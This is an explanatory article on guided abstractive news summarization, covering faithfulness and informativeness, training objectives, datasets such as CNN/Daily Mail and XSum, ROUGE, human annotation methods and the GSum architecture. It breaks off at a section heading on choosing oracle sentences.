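# Faithfulness and Informativeness in Guided News Summarization

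## What guided news summarization is

Guided news summarization is a natural language processing technique in which a program summarizes a news article using an extra input, called guidance, that indicates what the summary should be about. Guidance can be a few highlighted sentences, a list of keywords or names, or a score for the importance of each sentence.

Guided summarization responds to two faults in programs that summarize in their own words. Their summaries are sometimes unfaithful, meaning they include things the article does not support, and sometimes uninformative, meaning they leave out its main facts. The core studies date from 2021 and 2022, and some found that guidance improved faithfulness or informativeness while the other got worse.

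### Copying sentences and writing new ones

An extractive summarizer copies sentences from the article, while an abstractive summarizer writes new ones. *A Neural Attention Model for Abstractive Sentence Summarization* (Rush, Chopra and Weston, 2015) formally defines both as searches for the highest-scoring word sequence. The extractive system may use only words from the input, but the abstractive system may use any word in its vocabulary. Given a news sentence in which the Russian defense minister called for the creation of a joint front for combating terrorism, the paper's system produced the headline "russia calls for joint front against terrorism". An extractive system could not have written this headline because "russia", "calls" and "against" do not occur in the input.

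*Salience Allocation as Guidance for Abstractive Summarization* (Wang, Song et al., 2022) describes extractive summaries as faithful but poorly suited to articles that need rephrasing, and abstractive summaries as flexible but prone to invented content. Guidance is meant to keep the flexibility while reducing the invention.

### The two training objectives

The abstractive summarizers of this period are sequence-to-sequence models. One part of the neural network, the encoder, turns the article into numerical representations, and another part, the decoder, writes the summary one word at a time. At each step the decoder gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on the article x and on the words already written. The log-probability of a whole summary y is the sum over its words:

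log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

For training, researchers collect many articles with human-written summaries, the reference summaries, and adjust the model's parameters θ to make those summaries as probable as possible:

maximize over θ: Σᵢ log p(yⁱ | xⁱ; θ)

The training objective rewards the model for predicting the exact next word that the human wrote. If the model gave that word a probability of 0.5, the word contributes −0.69 to the sum; if it gave 0.01, the word contributes −4.6. The formula does not depend on whether the article supports the word. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that the objective therefore does not necessarily reward faithfulness.

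A model trained this way receives the article alone and is, in the terms of this field, unguided. Guidance adds a signal g to the condition. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *GSum*, whose model has a second input for the signal, write the new objective as:

maximize over θ: Σᵢ log p(yⁱ | xⁱ, gⁱ; θ)

Guidance takes some of the guesswork out of summarization. A summary of a report on a court case could reasonably focus on the verdict, the defendant or the dissenting judge, and an unguided model has to spread its probability over all of them. Once g contains the sentence about the verdict, most of the alternatives become unlikely, and the model mainly has to choose the wording.

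The formula doesn't specify where g comes from. During training, researchers can use the reference summary to choose it, for example by picking the article sentences that most resemble the summary (oracle guidance). In real use there is no reference summary, so a system must infer g from the article (predicted guidance) or a user must supply it. The guided objective keeps a weakness of the old one, since it still scores the model only on the reference's words. Any gain in faithfulness must come indirectly, from the model relying on g and so straying less from the article, as Dou and colleagues intended.

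### Datasets and base models

Four English-language news datasets recur in this research.

| Dataset | Pairs | Average input | Average summary | Style of summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | about 312,000 | 781 words | 56 words | bullet points, close to the article's wording |
| XSum | 226,711 | 431 words | 23 words | one sentence, much new wording |
| Newsroom | 1.3 million | 659 words | 27 words | from near-copies to free rewriting |
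| Gigaword | about 4 million | 31 words (first sentence only) | 8 words | headline |

The CNN/Daily Mail summaries are the bullet points that the two outlets publish with their stories, joined into one text that averages 3.75 sentences, according to *Get To The Point* (2017). Narayan, Cohen and Lapata built XSum from BBC articles in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (2018). They removed the professionally written introductory sentence from each article and used it as the summary. They found that about 17% of the words in CNN and Daily Mail summaries never appear in the article, compared with 36% in XSum.

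*Newsroom* (Grusky, Naaman and Artzi, 2018) collects the short descriptions that editors at 38 publishers wrote for search engines and social media between 1998 and 2017. The publishers' styles differ, so the summaries range from lightly trimmed article sentences to wholly new ones. Gigaword is a newswire archive without summaries, so Rush and colleagues turned it into a training set by treating each headline as the summary of the article's first sentence.

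Researchers usually start with a model already trained on a large body of general text, then train it further on article–summary pairs from these datasets. Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) pretrained BART by corrupting text and training the model to reconstruct the original. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) pretrained PEGASUS by removing whole important sentences from documents and training the model to write them from the remaining text.

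### Faithfulness as precision, informativeness as recall

Both qualities can be expressed as fractions. Precision is the share of a summary's content that the article supports, and recall is the share of the article's important facts that the summary includes. Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, a method for evaluating summaries, give formulas for each. Let S be the sentences of the summary and K a list of key facts, each a short statement of one piece of information. Then:

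faithfulness = (sentences in S without a factual error) / (all sentences in S)

completeness = (facts in K that the summary expresses) / (all facts in K)

They use "completeness" to mean informativeness. In their worked example, a three-sentence summary has only one correct sentence but expresses three of four key facts, so it scores 33% on faithfulness and 75% on completeness. The scores can differ this much because a sentence may convey a key fact and still get another detail wrong.

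How strictly to judge whether an article supports a summary is a matter of convention. Under the evaluation instructions in *Averaging Bias* (2026), a sentence counts as supported only if the article directly supports or trivially entails every claim in it. The annotation rules in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) treat a sentence as faithful even when it leaves out details, so a missing fact counts only against informativeness. Annotators in the guided-summarization studies also judged faithfulness and informativeness with separate yes/no questions.

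Faithfulness can rise while informativeness falls, and vice versa. A program that deletes every doubtful sentence raises its precision but loses the key facts that some of those sentences held. A program that tries to mention everything has more chances to make mistakes. Maynez and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, a program that merely repeats an article's first sentence is perfectly faithful, however little it conveys, because the article always supports that sentence.

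Milder cases are common. Wang and colleagues show summaries of a news story about a study of texting bans for drivers. The reference has three sentences: hospitalizations from crashes fell 7% in the states with bans, five states have no ban covering all drivers, and older drivers were more likely than younger ones to make a texting mistake. BART reproduced the first two almost word for word and left out the third. Measured against the reference, its summary contains no false statements but omits a third of the information.

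Recall is hard to measure on news because nobody has a complete list of the facts that matter in an article. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) avoids this problem by using Formula 1 racing instead, where a program can derive every relevant fact from the timing data. In the study, language models explained strategy decisions. In Portuguese, xAI's grok-4.3 had the highest precision, 0.89, but stated only 46% of the relevant facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.84. The models differed because Claude made 11.7 claims per explanation, while grok-4.3 made 4.3.

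The rankings deserve some caution because grok-4.3 led GPT-5.5 on precision by only 0.001, but the gap in recall is much too large to dismiss. The trade-off between precision and recall does not always hold. Small models that Santillana trained on the task reached 0.99 precision and 0.97 recall, although they did so by imitating the templates behind their training examples.

### Contradicting the article and adding to it

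A hallucination is summary content that the article does not support. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a survey, divides hallucinations into two types. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the article, usually by combining its material wrongly. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the article neither supports nor contradicts. In the survey's example, a text reports that the US drug regulator approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019 and that trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have begun. A summary saying that the regulator rejected the Ebola vaccine contains an intrinsic hallucination, and one saying that China has started COVID-19 vaccine trials contains an extrinsic hallucination.

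The terms come from Maynez and colleagues, who illustrate them with a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, whom the Conservatives had just picked to run for mayor of London. One model called his Labour rival, Sadiq Khan, a "former London mayor". This is an intrinsic error, because the article mentions both Khan and the mayoralty but names Boris Johnson as the mayor. Another model changed Goldsmith's first name to Nigel, which does not appear in the article.

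The journalist's own summary also contained an extrinsic hallucination. It dated the election to 2016, which is correct but not stated in the article. Maynez and colleagues would accept such additions when they are true and improve the summary. The stricter definition of "faithful", used in the rest of this subject, rules them out because a reader who has only the article cannot check them. The disagreement matters less than it seems for machine output, since over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in Maynez and colleagues' study were wrong.

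### Unsupported content in the reference summaries

Unsupported details like the stray "2016" are typical of XSum. Maynez and colleagues took 500 XSum articles and had trained annotators mark the unsupported words in each article's reference summary and in summaries from four models, with three annotators per summary. They counted a summary as hallucinated only if all three had marked at least one word. Even so, 76.9% of the human-written references contained hallucinations. Extrinsic ones appeared in 73.1% of the references and intrinsic ones in 7.4%.

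The introductory sentence of a BBC story is the natural place for a full name, a year or a job title, and the body doesn't need to repeat them. When the dataset separates that sentence from the body, the remaining article lacks those facts, through no carelessness by the journalist.

The training objective then encourages hallucination. When an article gives no year but its reference contains "2016", the model assigns the year a low probability and is penalized heavily, so it learns to supply years that are not in the text. The models' results fit this account. Between 73.1% and 79.3% of their summaries contained hallucinations, about the same rate as in the references, and most of these were again extrinsic. Intrinsic errors, which misrepresent the article, occurred in 16.9% to 19.9% of the models' summaries. This is more than twice the rate in the references, so training on the references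 cannot fully explain them.

Human annotations in the survey by Li and colleagues show the same pattern. BART's summaries were unfaithful in 66.7% of cases on XSum and 24.7% on CNN/Daily Mail, and PEGASUS's were unfaithful in 60.7% and 13.3%. Li and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the references. That is plausible, but the datasets also differ in how much they encourage copying, and Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) found in *Faithful or Extractive?* that models that copy more of the article are faithful more often. This comparison cannot separate the two causes. Ladhak and colleagues took their own news data from Gigaword, avoiding CNN/Daily Mail because its references are so extractive and XSum because so many of its references contain hallucinations.

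### ROUGE, and the move to large language models

Most papers in this field report ROUGE, an automatic score of the word overlap between a system's summary and the reference. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 shared word pairs, and ROUGE-L the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. ROUGE is easy to compute and sensitive to which content a summary includes. In Narayan and colleagues' experiments, copying the first four sentences of each Daily Mail article scored 40.7 on ROUGE-1, while copying the first sentence of each XSum article scored 16.3.

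ROUGE doesn't use the article, so it can't detect unsupported claims. One summary in the Goldsmith example got his first name, his party and the election result wrong but still had a ROUGE-1 of 45.7, compared with 66.7 for a faithful summary. Adding an unsupported "2016" would have raised its score, because "2016" appears in the reference.

In their annotated summaries, Maynez and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.20 between ROUGE-1 and human judgments of faithfulness. An entailment classifier, a model that estimates whether one text follows from another, reached 0.43. ROUGE is better at comparing whole systems. On a benchmark of 2,246 summaries by nine systems, Song and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.33 for individual summaries and 0.88 for the ranking of the systems. ROUGE can therefore separate strong summarizers from weak ones, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular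 summary is faithful to its article.

Since these studies, summarization has moved to large language models, which write summaries from instructions and need no training on a news dataset. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* that human reviewers generally prefer these models' summaries to the reference summaries, which weakens any score based on overlap with a reference. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) report in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* that language models are now also used to judge faithfulness, and that their judgments are often closer to human judgments than other automatic measures are. Hallucination is rarer in larger models but still occurs.

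## How people judge faithfulness and informativeness

ROUGE compares a summary with the reference, not the article, so researchers have to ask people whether a summary is faithful. The simplest way is to ask several annotators a few yes/no questions about each summary and count the answers. Small differences in how the questions are worded and the answers counted change what the percentages mean.

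### Yes/no questions about headlines

Song, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A New Approach to Overgenerating and Scoring Abstractive Summaries*, built a program that writes several headlines of different lengths for the same news sentence. To find out how many of the headlines were usable, they proceeded as follows:

1. They drew 500 random items, each a single news sentence, from the Gigaword test set.
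2. Their program wrote seven headlines for each item, from 7 to 13 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). This made 3,500 headlines.
3. A native English speaker answered the questions for several items, and all annotators received these answers as a guide.
4. The annotators, whom they hired through the crowdsourcing platform Appen, read all the headlines for an item before they saw the source sentence.
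5. Five annotators answered three yes/no questions about each headline: whether it conveys the main points of the source, whether it preserves the meaning of the source, and whether it is grammatical.
6. If most of the five said yes, the headline counted as "admissible" on that question.

Reading the headline before the article helps annotators notice invented content, because they will look for the headline's details in the article and fail to find the invented ones. Annotators who read the article first can easily overlook an invented detail.

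In the paper's example, Bosnian President Alija Izetbegovic accuses the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadzic of trying to sway the US Congress against approving troops for the former Yugoslavia. The headline "Izetbegovic blasts Karadzic" preserves the meaning but fails on the main points because it omits the accusation. "Karadzic seeks to sway US Congress" passes on all three questions, but a stricter annotator could have rejected it because the source reports this only as an accusation.

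| Headlines judged | Main points | Meaning preserved | Grammatical | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven per item | 80.7% | 82.6% | 96.5% | 74.2% |
| One per item, chosen for its length | 82.8% | 86.0% | 97.4% | 77.8% |
| One per item, chosen by a quality classifier | 93.0% | 90.8% | 97.0% | 88.2% |

The failures overlap a great deal. The failure rates on the three questions add up to 40.2%, but only 25.8% of the headlines failed at least one question. Poor headlines may be poor in several ways, or an annotator who has just rejected a headline on one question may judge it more harshly on the next. The paper's example is slight evidence for the second explanation. "Karadzic misleading US Congress" gets a "no" even for grammar, though it is no less grammatical than many headlines.

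The annotators clearly preferred the headlines chosen by the classifier to those chosen for their length, even though the headlines chosen for length had a higher ROUGE-1 on the full test set (39.3 versus 36.7).

### The same method for whole articles

Wang and colleagues adapted these questions for full news articles. Kaiqiang Song, the first author of the headline study, was also one of the two lead authors of this one. They picked 100 articles at random from the CNN/Daily Mail test set and showed annotators four summaries of each: the reference, one by the unguided model BART, and two by guided systems. Three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, another crowdsourcing platform, judged the summaries of each article and ranked them. Their questions were:

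- Informativeness: "Does the summary include the major information from the news?"
- Faithfulness: "Does the summary give any additional information not covered by the news?"
- Fluency: "Is the summary grammatical and well-formed?"

To judge faithfulness, annotators now decide whether the summary adds anything to the source, rather than whether it preserves the source's meaning, as they did before.

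Song and colleagues took the majority answer for each headline, so a vote of three to two counted the same as five to nothing. Wang and colleagues instead report the share of all answers that were positive, so a split vote counts differently from a unanimous one. Their percentages are all multiples of 1/297, which suggests that the final count covered 99 articles with three votes each. If so, one vote moves a score by about a third of a percentage point.

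### Which answer is the good one

A "yes" answer is a good rating for informativeness and fluency but a bad one for faithfulness. However, the results table in Wang and colleagues' paper labels all three columns as percentages of positive votes and defines "positive" as "Yes". Wang and colleagues treat a higher number as better in every column and conclude that the guided systems are more faithful than BART. If the faithfulness column really counted "yes" answers, the results would mean that the guided systems are less faithful than BART.

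Most likely, "positive" means favourable and the gloss "Yes" fits only the other two questions. BART's faithfulness score of about 77% supports this reading, because if these were "yes" answers, annotators would have found added information in about three out of four of its summaries. Human annotations in the survey by Li and colleagues put BART's rate of unfaithful summaries on the same dataset at 24.7%, which would leave about 75% faithful, although different annotators produced that figure under different rules. It is safest to read the scores as the percentage of answers that favour the summary, which on the faithfulness question is the percentage of "no" answers.

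Mixing questions where "yes" is favourable with questions where it is unfavourable also makes the results sensitive to careless work. An annotator who always clicks "yes" rates every summary as informative and fluent but unfaithful. If a tenth of the answers came from such annotators, a system that should score 90% on faithfulness would score 81%, and one that should score 80% would score 72%. The gap between them would shrink from 10 points to 9, and the informativeness scores would be too high.

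### A worked example

Suppose a local newspaper reports that the town council of Harwick has voted to close a bridge. The town and the story are invented. The article contains five key facts:

1. The council voted to close the Mill Street bridge for repairs.
2. Inspectors found cracks in two of its piers.
3. The closure will last 14 months.
4. The repairs will cost $12 million.
5. Shop owners oppose the closure.

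The article also mentions that the bus company supports the closure. Three programs summarize it:

- **Summary A:** Harwick council has voted to close the Mill Street bridge for repairs. Inspectors found cracks in two of its piers.
- **Summary B:** Harwick council has voted to close the Mill Street bridge for 14 months of repairs costing $12 million. Inspectors found cracks in two of its piers. The bus company opposes the closure, but shop owners support it.
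- **Summary C:** Harwick council has voted to close the 60-year-old Mill Street bridge for 14 months of repairs costing $12 million. Inspectors found cracks in two of its piers. Shop owners oppose the closure.

| Summary | Includes the major information? | Gives additional information? | Sentences without an error | Key facts included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | depends on the annotator | no | 2 of 2 | 2 of 5 |
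| B | probably yes | no, if taken literally | 2 of 3 | 4 of 5 |
| C | yes | yes | 2 of 3 | 5 of 5 |

Summary B makes a serious error by swapping the positions of the shop owners and the bus company. But everything in it comes from the article, so an annotator who takes the question literally will say that it adds nothing, which gives it a perfect faithfulness score. Summary C gets zero because the article doesn't give the age of the bridge. Other annotators would count the swapped positions as additional information, so B's score depends on how each person understands the question. With Song and colleagues' question about preserving the meaning, B would probably fail and C would probably pass.

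Contradictions like the one in B are common on CNN/Daily Mail. Durmus, He and Diab (2020) examined several summarizers from before BART in *FEQA*, a study of how to measure faithfulness. They found that the models trained on CNN/Daily Mail more often contradicted the article, while those trained on XSum more often added to it. Most of the CNN/Daily Mail errors came from wrongly joining pieces of the article. For example, given a story about a woman born on March 5, 1898, who had died shortly after turning 117, one summarizer wrote that she "has died on March 5, 1898", combining the article's report of her death with her birth date.

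People who write errors on purpose also reuse the article's material. For *BUMP*, a test set for automatic faithfulness measures, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to insert a single error into each CNN/Daily Mail reference summary. When the annotators were free to choose the error, 67 of the 196 errors used information from the article and 123 introduced new information. Some errors are hard to classify. One annotator changed the value of a drug haul from $105 million to $250 million, taking the 250 from the weight in kilograms of a cocaine seizure in the same article, so it is unclear whether "$250 million" counts as new information.

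The faithfulness question also doesn't measure how many errors a summary contains. Annotators answer "yes" for Summary C, where only the bridge's age is invented, and they would still answer "yes" if the builder, the vote count, the opening date and the mayor's name were invented too. A system that makes one error per summary would get the same score as a system that makes five.

Informativeness is hard to judge because annotators can disagree about which facts are "major". Summary A gives the decision and the reason for it. One annotator may find that enough, while another may insist on the length of the closure or the cost. With three annotators, A could score 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% without anyone misreading it. This problem is smaller for headlines, because a single source sentence has few facts to choose from.

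### Splitting the judgment into steps

Durmus and colleagues tried to reduce disagreement by having annotators judge single sentences in a fixed order. In a pilot study, annotators had disagreed over incoherent sentences such as "Chelsea beat Chelsea 5-3 in the Premier League on Saturday", which are hard to call either faithful or unfaithful. The new procedure removed such sentences first:

1. Annotators see only the summary sentence and decide whether it makes sense or is nonsensical. If it makes sense, they say whether it has minor grammatical problems.
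2. If at least four of five annotators find that the sentence makes sense, it can go on to the next stage.
3. Annotators then see the article as well and decide whether the sentence is faithful. The guidelines tell them to avoid using general knowledge.
4. If they choose "unfaithful", they say whether the information is missing from the article or conflicts with it.

The last step catches an error that the additional-information question misses, since an annotator can record the swapped positions in Summary B as a conflict. However, the method does not measure informativeness, because a single sentence cannot show what the whole summary left out. Durmus and colleagues also excluded sentences copied from the article, whether whole or as one continuous piece, so their scores describe only the part of each system's output that is more likely to be unfaithful.

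People judged the faithfulness of 200 sentences from each system. Three of the four systems trained on CNN/Daily Mail scored between 64% and 70%, and the fourth, BERTSum, scored 95%. On XSum, the scores ranged from 39% to 61%.

Agreement, measured as the share of annotators who gave the majority answer, was 76–77% for the three weaker CNN/Daily Mail systems, 95% for BERTSum and 70–72% for the XSum systems. Five annotators answering by coin toss would average 69%, so agreement on individual XSum sentences was hardly better than chance. BERTSum's 95% is high mostly because nearly all annotators called nearly every sentence faithful.

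An average over hundreds of votes can still separate two systems, even when the verdict on any one sentence is unreliable. Random votes would give every system about 50%, but the XSum systems ranged from 39% to 61%, so the annotators were not just guessing.

### Rating scales

Annotators can also rate a summary on a scale, which lets them distinguish one small error from five serious ones. The evaluation of GSum used a scale from 1 to 3. The evaluation of FROST, a model that plans the names, dates and numbers before it writes, used a scale from 1 to 5.

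Ratings are harder to interpret, because one annotator's 3 may be another's 4, and an average of 3 can come from two 3s or from a 1 and a 5. Researchers who later need to label each summary as faithful or unfaithful have to pick a cut-off, and *Averaging Bias* documents how much their choices differ. For SummEval, a collection of CNN/Daily Mail summaries rated from 1 to 5, a summary counts as faithful only if every annotator gave it a 5, so ratings of 5, 5 and 4 lead to the same label as 1, 1 and 1. For FRANK, another collection, a summary counts as faithful if most annotators found no factual error. A summary that two of three annotators consider flawless would therefore be faithful under the FRANK rule but not under the SummEval rule.

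### Checking fact by fact

The most detailed method replaces the overall impression with a list. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* introduced a benchmark called MSumBench, in which annotators check each summary sentence for factual errors and then check which key facts the summary expresses. It uses *FineSurE*'s scores for faithfulness and completeness, together with one for conciseness. If K is the list of key facts and S the sentences of the summary, then:

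conciseness = (sentences in S that express at least one fact in K) / (all sentences in S)

Conciseness falls when a summary includes sentences on minor matters. In the bridge example, Summary A scores 100% on faithfulness, 40% on completeness and 100% on conciseness. Summary B scores 67%, 80% and 67%, and Summary C scores 67%, 100% and 100%. These scores describe the summaries much better than the yes/no answers. However, B and C tie on faithfulness because a reversed position and an invented age each make one of three sentences unfaithful, and the formula weights them equally.

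Language models produced the lists of key facts. For news, the researchers studied reference summaries and identified seven kinds of information that such summaries usually contain, including the main topic, background, official statements and counterarguments. GPT-4o then proposed key facts for each article, and three models voted on which to keep. The lists for the 25 news articles average 15.7 key facts.

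A list makes explicit which facts count as "major," but someone still has to decide what goes on it. The researchers compared their lists with those from an earlier method that used the same criteria for every kind of text. For news, 36% of the facts on the new lists were missing from the old ones. Two experts preferred the new lists for 68% of the news articles, though they agreed with each other only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

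The standard is also much stricter than the one annotators seem to apply on their own. In MSumBench, BART's English summaries contained 25% of the key facts on average, and those of the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, contained 55%. In Wang and colleagues' study, annotators voted 87% of the time that BART's summaries included the major information. The figures are not directly comparable, since MSumBench also covers medical papers, government reports and conversations. Still, the large gap suggests that people say "yes" when they recognize the main story, even if most of the key facts are missing.

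Checking facts one by one also takes a lot of work. MSumBench reports 9,951 sentence checks and 188,800 key-fact checks for its 2,250 summaries, or about 88 judgments per summary, compared with three in the yes/no method. Three annotators made each MSumBench judgment.

### Agreement, and agreement with a machine

MSumBench measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when annotators agree no more than chance and 1 when they always agree. Unlike the percentages in Durmus and colleagues' study, alpha corrects for chance agreement. Across all texts, it was 0.58 for faithfulness and 0.79 for key facts. For news, it was 0.67 for faithfulness and 0.70 for key facts. Annotators agreed more on whether a summary mentions a given fact than on whether a sentence is faithful, although the difference was small for news.

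High agreement between annotators doesn't guarantee that their answers are correct. The annotators of an earlier benchmark, UniSumEval, saw a language model's verdict on each sentence before giving their own. Two experts rechecked a sample of 624 sentences and found that the annotators' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful sentences) was only 80%. In 95% of the cases where the annotators were wrong, they had given the same answer as the model, so they agreed with each other partly because they were all copying it.

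MSumBench responded by showing annotators arguments on both sides. One language model argues that the sentence is faithful, a second argues that it is not, and a third reviews their arguments and suggests a verdict. Experts checked a sample of the same size and found a balanced accuracy of 93%. Annotators still see a suggested verdict, so some of the agreement in MSumBench may also come from the machine's suggestions.

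### When the answer depends on what the reader knows

Some disagreements come from differences in background knowledge rather than carelessness. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) discuss an article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus. According to the article, in 1963 he became the youngest person to wear a green jacket, and by 1986 he had six. A summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Readers who know that the Masters winner receives a green jacket will find this sentence fully supported, but others will find no mention of a Masters win in that passage.

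Ding and colleagues give such sentences a category of their own. Let D be the article, E the reader's outside knowledge and s the sentence, and let ⊨ mean "logically implies". Leaving aside sentences that state no facts, their main categories are:

- Supported: D ⊨ s
- Contradicting: D ⊨ not s
- Out-Dependent: D alone does not imply s, but D and E together do
- Fabricated: D does not contradict s, and even D and E together do not imply it

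A sentence is ambiguous if it has several readings that belong in different categories. For example, one article reports Turkey's claim that a jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", and a summary changes this to Syrian airspace. Whether the summary is correct depends on what "its" refers to.

They applied the scheme to 2,044 sentences from summaries by several language models. About 74% were supported, 15% were contradicting or fabricated, 9% were Out-Dependent, and fewer than 1% were ambiguous. When the question is yes/no, annotators have to guess which answer to give for Out-Dependent sentences. Durmus and colleagues' instruction to avoid general knowledge and Wang and colleagues' phrase "not covered by the news" both resolve this in principle, but people don't always notice that they are using what they know.

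If this 9% of sentences is spread independently across summaries, about 31% of four-sentence summaries contain at least one. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, Out-Dependent and ambiguous sentences together made up 16%, so about half of four-sentence summaries would contain at least one under the same assumption. The annotators' knowledge therefore matters more for these models than the overall figure suggests.

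Ding and colleagues also reviewed labels from FaithBench, an earlier benchmark with vaguer intermediate categories. One summary referred to the 2014 Booker Prize shortlist, but the article mentioned only that it was the prize's 46th year. All the annotators accepted the sentence, although they could not confirm the year from the article. Another summary credited the golfer Camilo Villegas with tying a record by hitting two holes-in-one. The record in the article was for a combined five holes-in-one by all players in one day. Of four annotators, one called the claim acceptable and two called it questionable, though it is wrong according to the article.

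### Overlooking small errors

Under the usual definition, a single unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* tests whether the labels in existing benchmarks follow this rule. Five language models judged every sentence in four collections of labelled texts, giving 1 for faithful and 0 for unfaithful. The researchers then combined the sentence scores by taking either the minimum, which follows the strict rule and is 0 if any sentence is unfaithful, or the mean, which gives partial credit. For Summary B in the bridge example, with scores of 1, 1 and 0, the minimum is 0 and the mean is 0.67.

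If the labels followed the strict rule and the models judged sentences accurately enough, the labels should correlate more strongly with the minimum than with the mean. In two of the collections, they correlated more strongly with the mean for all five models. In the other two, one of which consists of CNN/Daily Mail summaries, this was true for three of the five.

The evidence for news is weaker than this suggests. The statistically clearest result is on HaluEval, where the most accurate model's correlations were 0.39 with the minimum and 0.47 with the mean. But HaluEval's labels did not come from annotators. It assumes that CNN/Daily Mail reference summaries are faithful and uses ChatGPT to write unfaithful versions. So the result shows that some references contain errors, not that annotators overlooked them.

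On the CNN/Daily Mail collection with human labels, the same model's correlations were almost equal, at 0.39 and 0.41. The argument also holds only if the models misjudge fewer than 17.5% of sentences in that collection. Their estimated error rates were 12% to 16%, but the upper bounds of the confidence intervals were 22% to 26%.

Direct checks are more convincing. Among the CNN/Daily Mail summaries that people had labelled faithful, the researchers found only 2% in which all five models flagged at least one sentence as unfaithful. They reread the flagged sentences and confirmed 10 of 13 as unfaithful. The 2% is probably too low, because the models missed subtle errors that a human reader found in a separate sample.

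Annotators also miss errors within single sentences. In MSumBench, all five models found an unsupported claim in 9.8% of the sentences that annotators had labelled faithful, and a manual check of ten confirmed five. One sentence reported a 40% increase in sales-tax collection, but according to the source, collection stood at 40%, up from 32% a year earlier. If half of the flagged sentences are wrong, about 5% of the sentences labelled faithful contain an error, though ten cases are too few for a firm estimate. Errors at that rate matter for close comparisons, such as the one by Wang and colleagues, where BART and the two guided systems are within three points of each other on faithfulness.

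## Guidance as a second input: sentences, keywords, relations and retrieved summaries

Dou and colleagues designed GSum, one of the two guided systems in Wang and colleagues' evaluation, to compare different kinds of guidance. Most earlier guided summarizers used a single kind, each in its own design, so it was unclear which kind worked best. GSum accepts any guidance that can be written as text. Dou and colleagues tested four kinds: sentences highlighted in the article, keywords, relations between people and things, and summaries of similar articles.

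### Two encoders and one decoder

GSum takes an existing summarizer and adds a second encoder, which reads the guidance. One version starts from BART and another from BertAbs, an abstractive summarizer whose encoder comes from the pretrained language model BERT.

In the BertAbs version, the two encoders each have 13 layers and share their word embeddings and bottom 12 layers. Sharing saves memory and computation. Dou and colleagues also conjectured that an article and its guidance differ mainly in high-level features, which the top layers capture. The article and guidance don't interact until the decoder.

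The decoder is a stack of identical layers. For each position in the summary it keeps a vector y, and each layer updates y in four steps:

y = LN(y + SelfAttn(y))

y = LN(y + CrossAttn(y, g))

y = LN(y + CrossAttn(y, x))

y = LN(y + FeedForward(y))

Here g and x are the encoded guidance and the encoded article. Self-attention brings in information from the summary words written so far. The two cross-attention steps bring in information from the guidance and then the article. The feed-forward step transforms each vector separately. Each step adds its result to the old y, so earlier information is not lost, and LN (layer normalization) rescales the numbers to keep training stable. An ordinary decoder has the same steps except the one that uses g.

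Cross-attention is a weighted average. In its simplest form, for the encoded guidance words g₁, g₂ and so on:

CrossAttn(y, g) = Σⱼ αⱼ V gⱼ, where αⱼ = exp(Qy · Kgⱼ / √d) / Σₖ exp(Qy · Kgₖ / √d)

Q, K and V are learned matrices, and d is the length of the vectors Qy and Kgⱼ. Each guidance word gets a score for how well it matches the current position, and the exponentials turn the scores into weights that add up to 1. For three words with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

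The decoder attends to the guidance before the article, so y already contains information from the guidance when the article step begins. The guidance therefore affects which article words get high weights. Dou and colleagues intended the article step to fill in details that the guidance lacks, such as the name that a pronoun refers to.

One of their sample outputs shows this. The article is about Nathan Dailo, a Sydney father who posted a video of himself getting his baby son to sleep by stroking the boy's face with tissue paper. The guidance for one summary consisted of two relations: a father gliding a piece of tissue paper, and a clip showing him over his son's face. The summary also gave Dailo's name, his city and the 42 seconds the method takes, all of which are in the article. Some earlier systems could not have added these details because they passed only the selected sentences to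 the summarizer.

The equations do not require the summary to follow the guidance or stay within the article. The model learns from its training examples how much to rely on the guidance and how much on the article.

### How the four signals are made

For each signal, Dou and colleagues needed both an oracle version and a predicted version.

| Signal | Oracle version | Predicted version |
|---|---|---|
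| Highlighted sentences | the article sentences that together have the highest ROUGE with the reference | sentences chosen by an extractive summarizer, BertExt or MatchSum |
| Keywords | keywords from the oracle sentences, keeping only those that also occur in the reference | keywords generated by a BertAbs model |
| Relations | triples from the article that together have the highest ROUGE with the reference | triples generated by a BertAbs model |
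| Retrieved summaries | five training summaries most similar to the reference | summaries of the five training articles most similar to the new article |

BertExt is an extractive counterpart of BertAbs, and MatchSum improves on BertExt by reranking its candidate summaries. TextRank, an algorithm that ranks words by their connections to other words in the text, finds the keywords. A relation is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Barack Obama, was born in, Hawaii). An existing program, Stanford OpenIE, extracts the triples, which are then converted to ordinary text for the guidance encoder.

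Keywords may have an advantage over sentences, because a full sentence often contains material that doesn't belong in a summary and could distract the model. But a list of keywords doesn't include how they are connected.

The signals also carry different risks of hallucination. Highlighted sentences always come from the article. Oracle keywords and relations do too, but BertAbs generates the predicted ones and can produce words that the article doesn't contain. Retrieved summaries describe other events, so most of their details are wrong for the new article.

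### Choosing the oracle sentences

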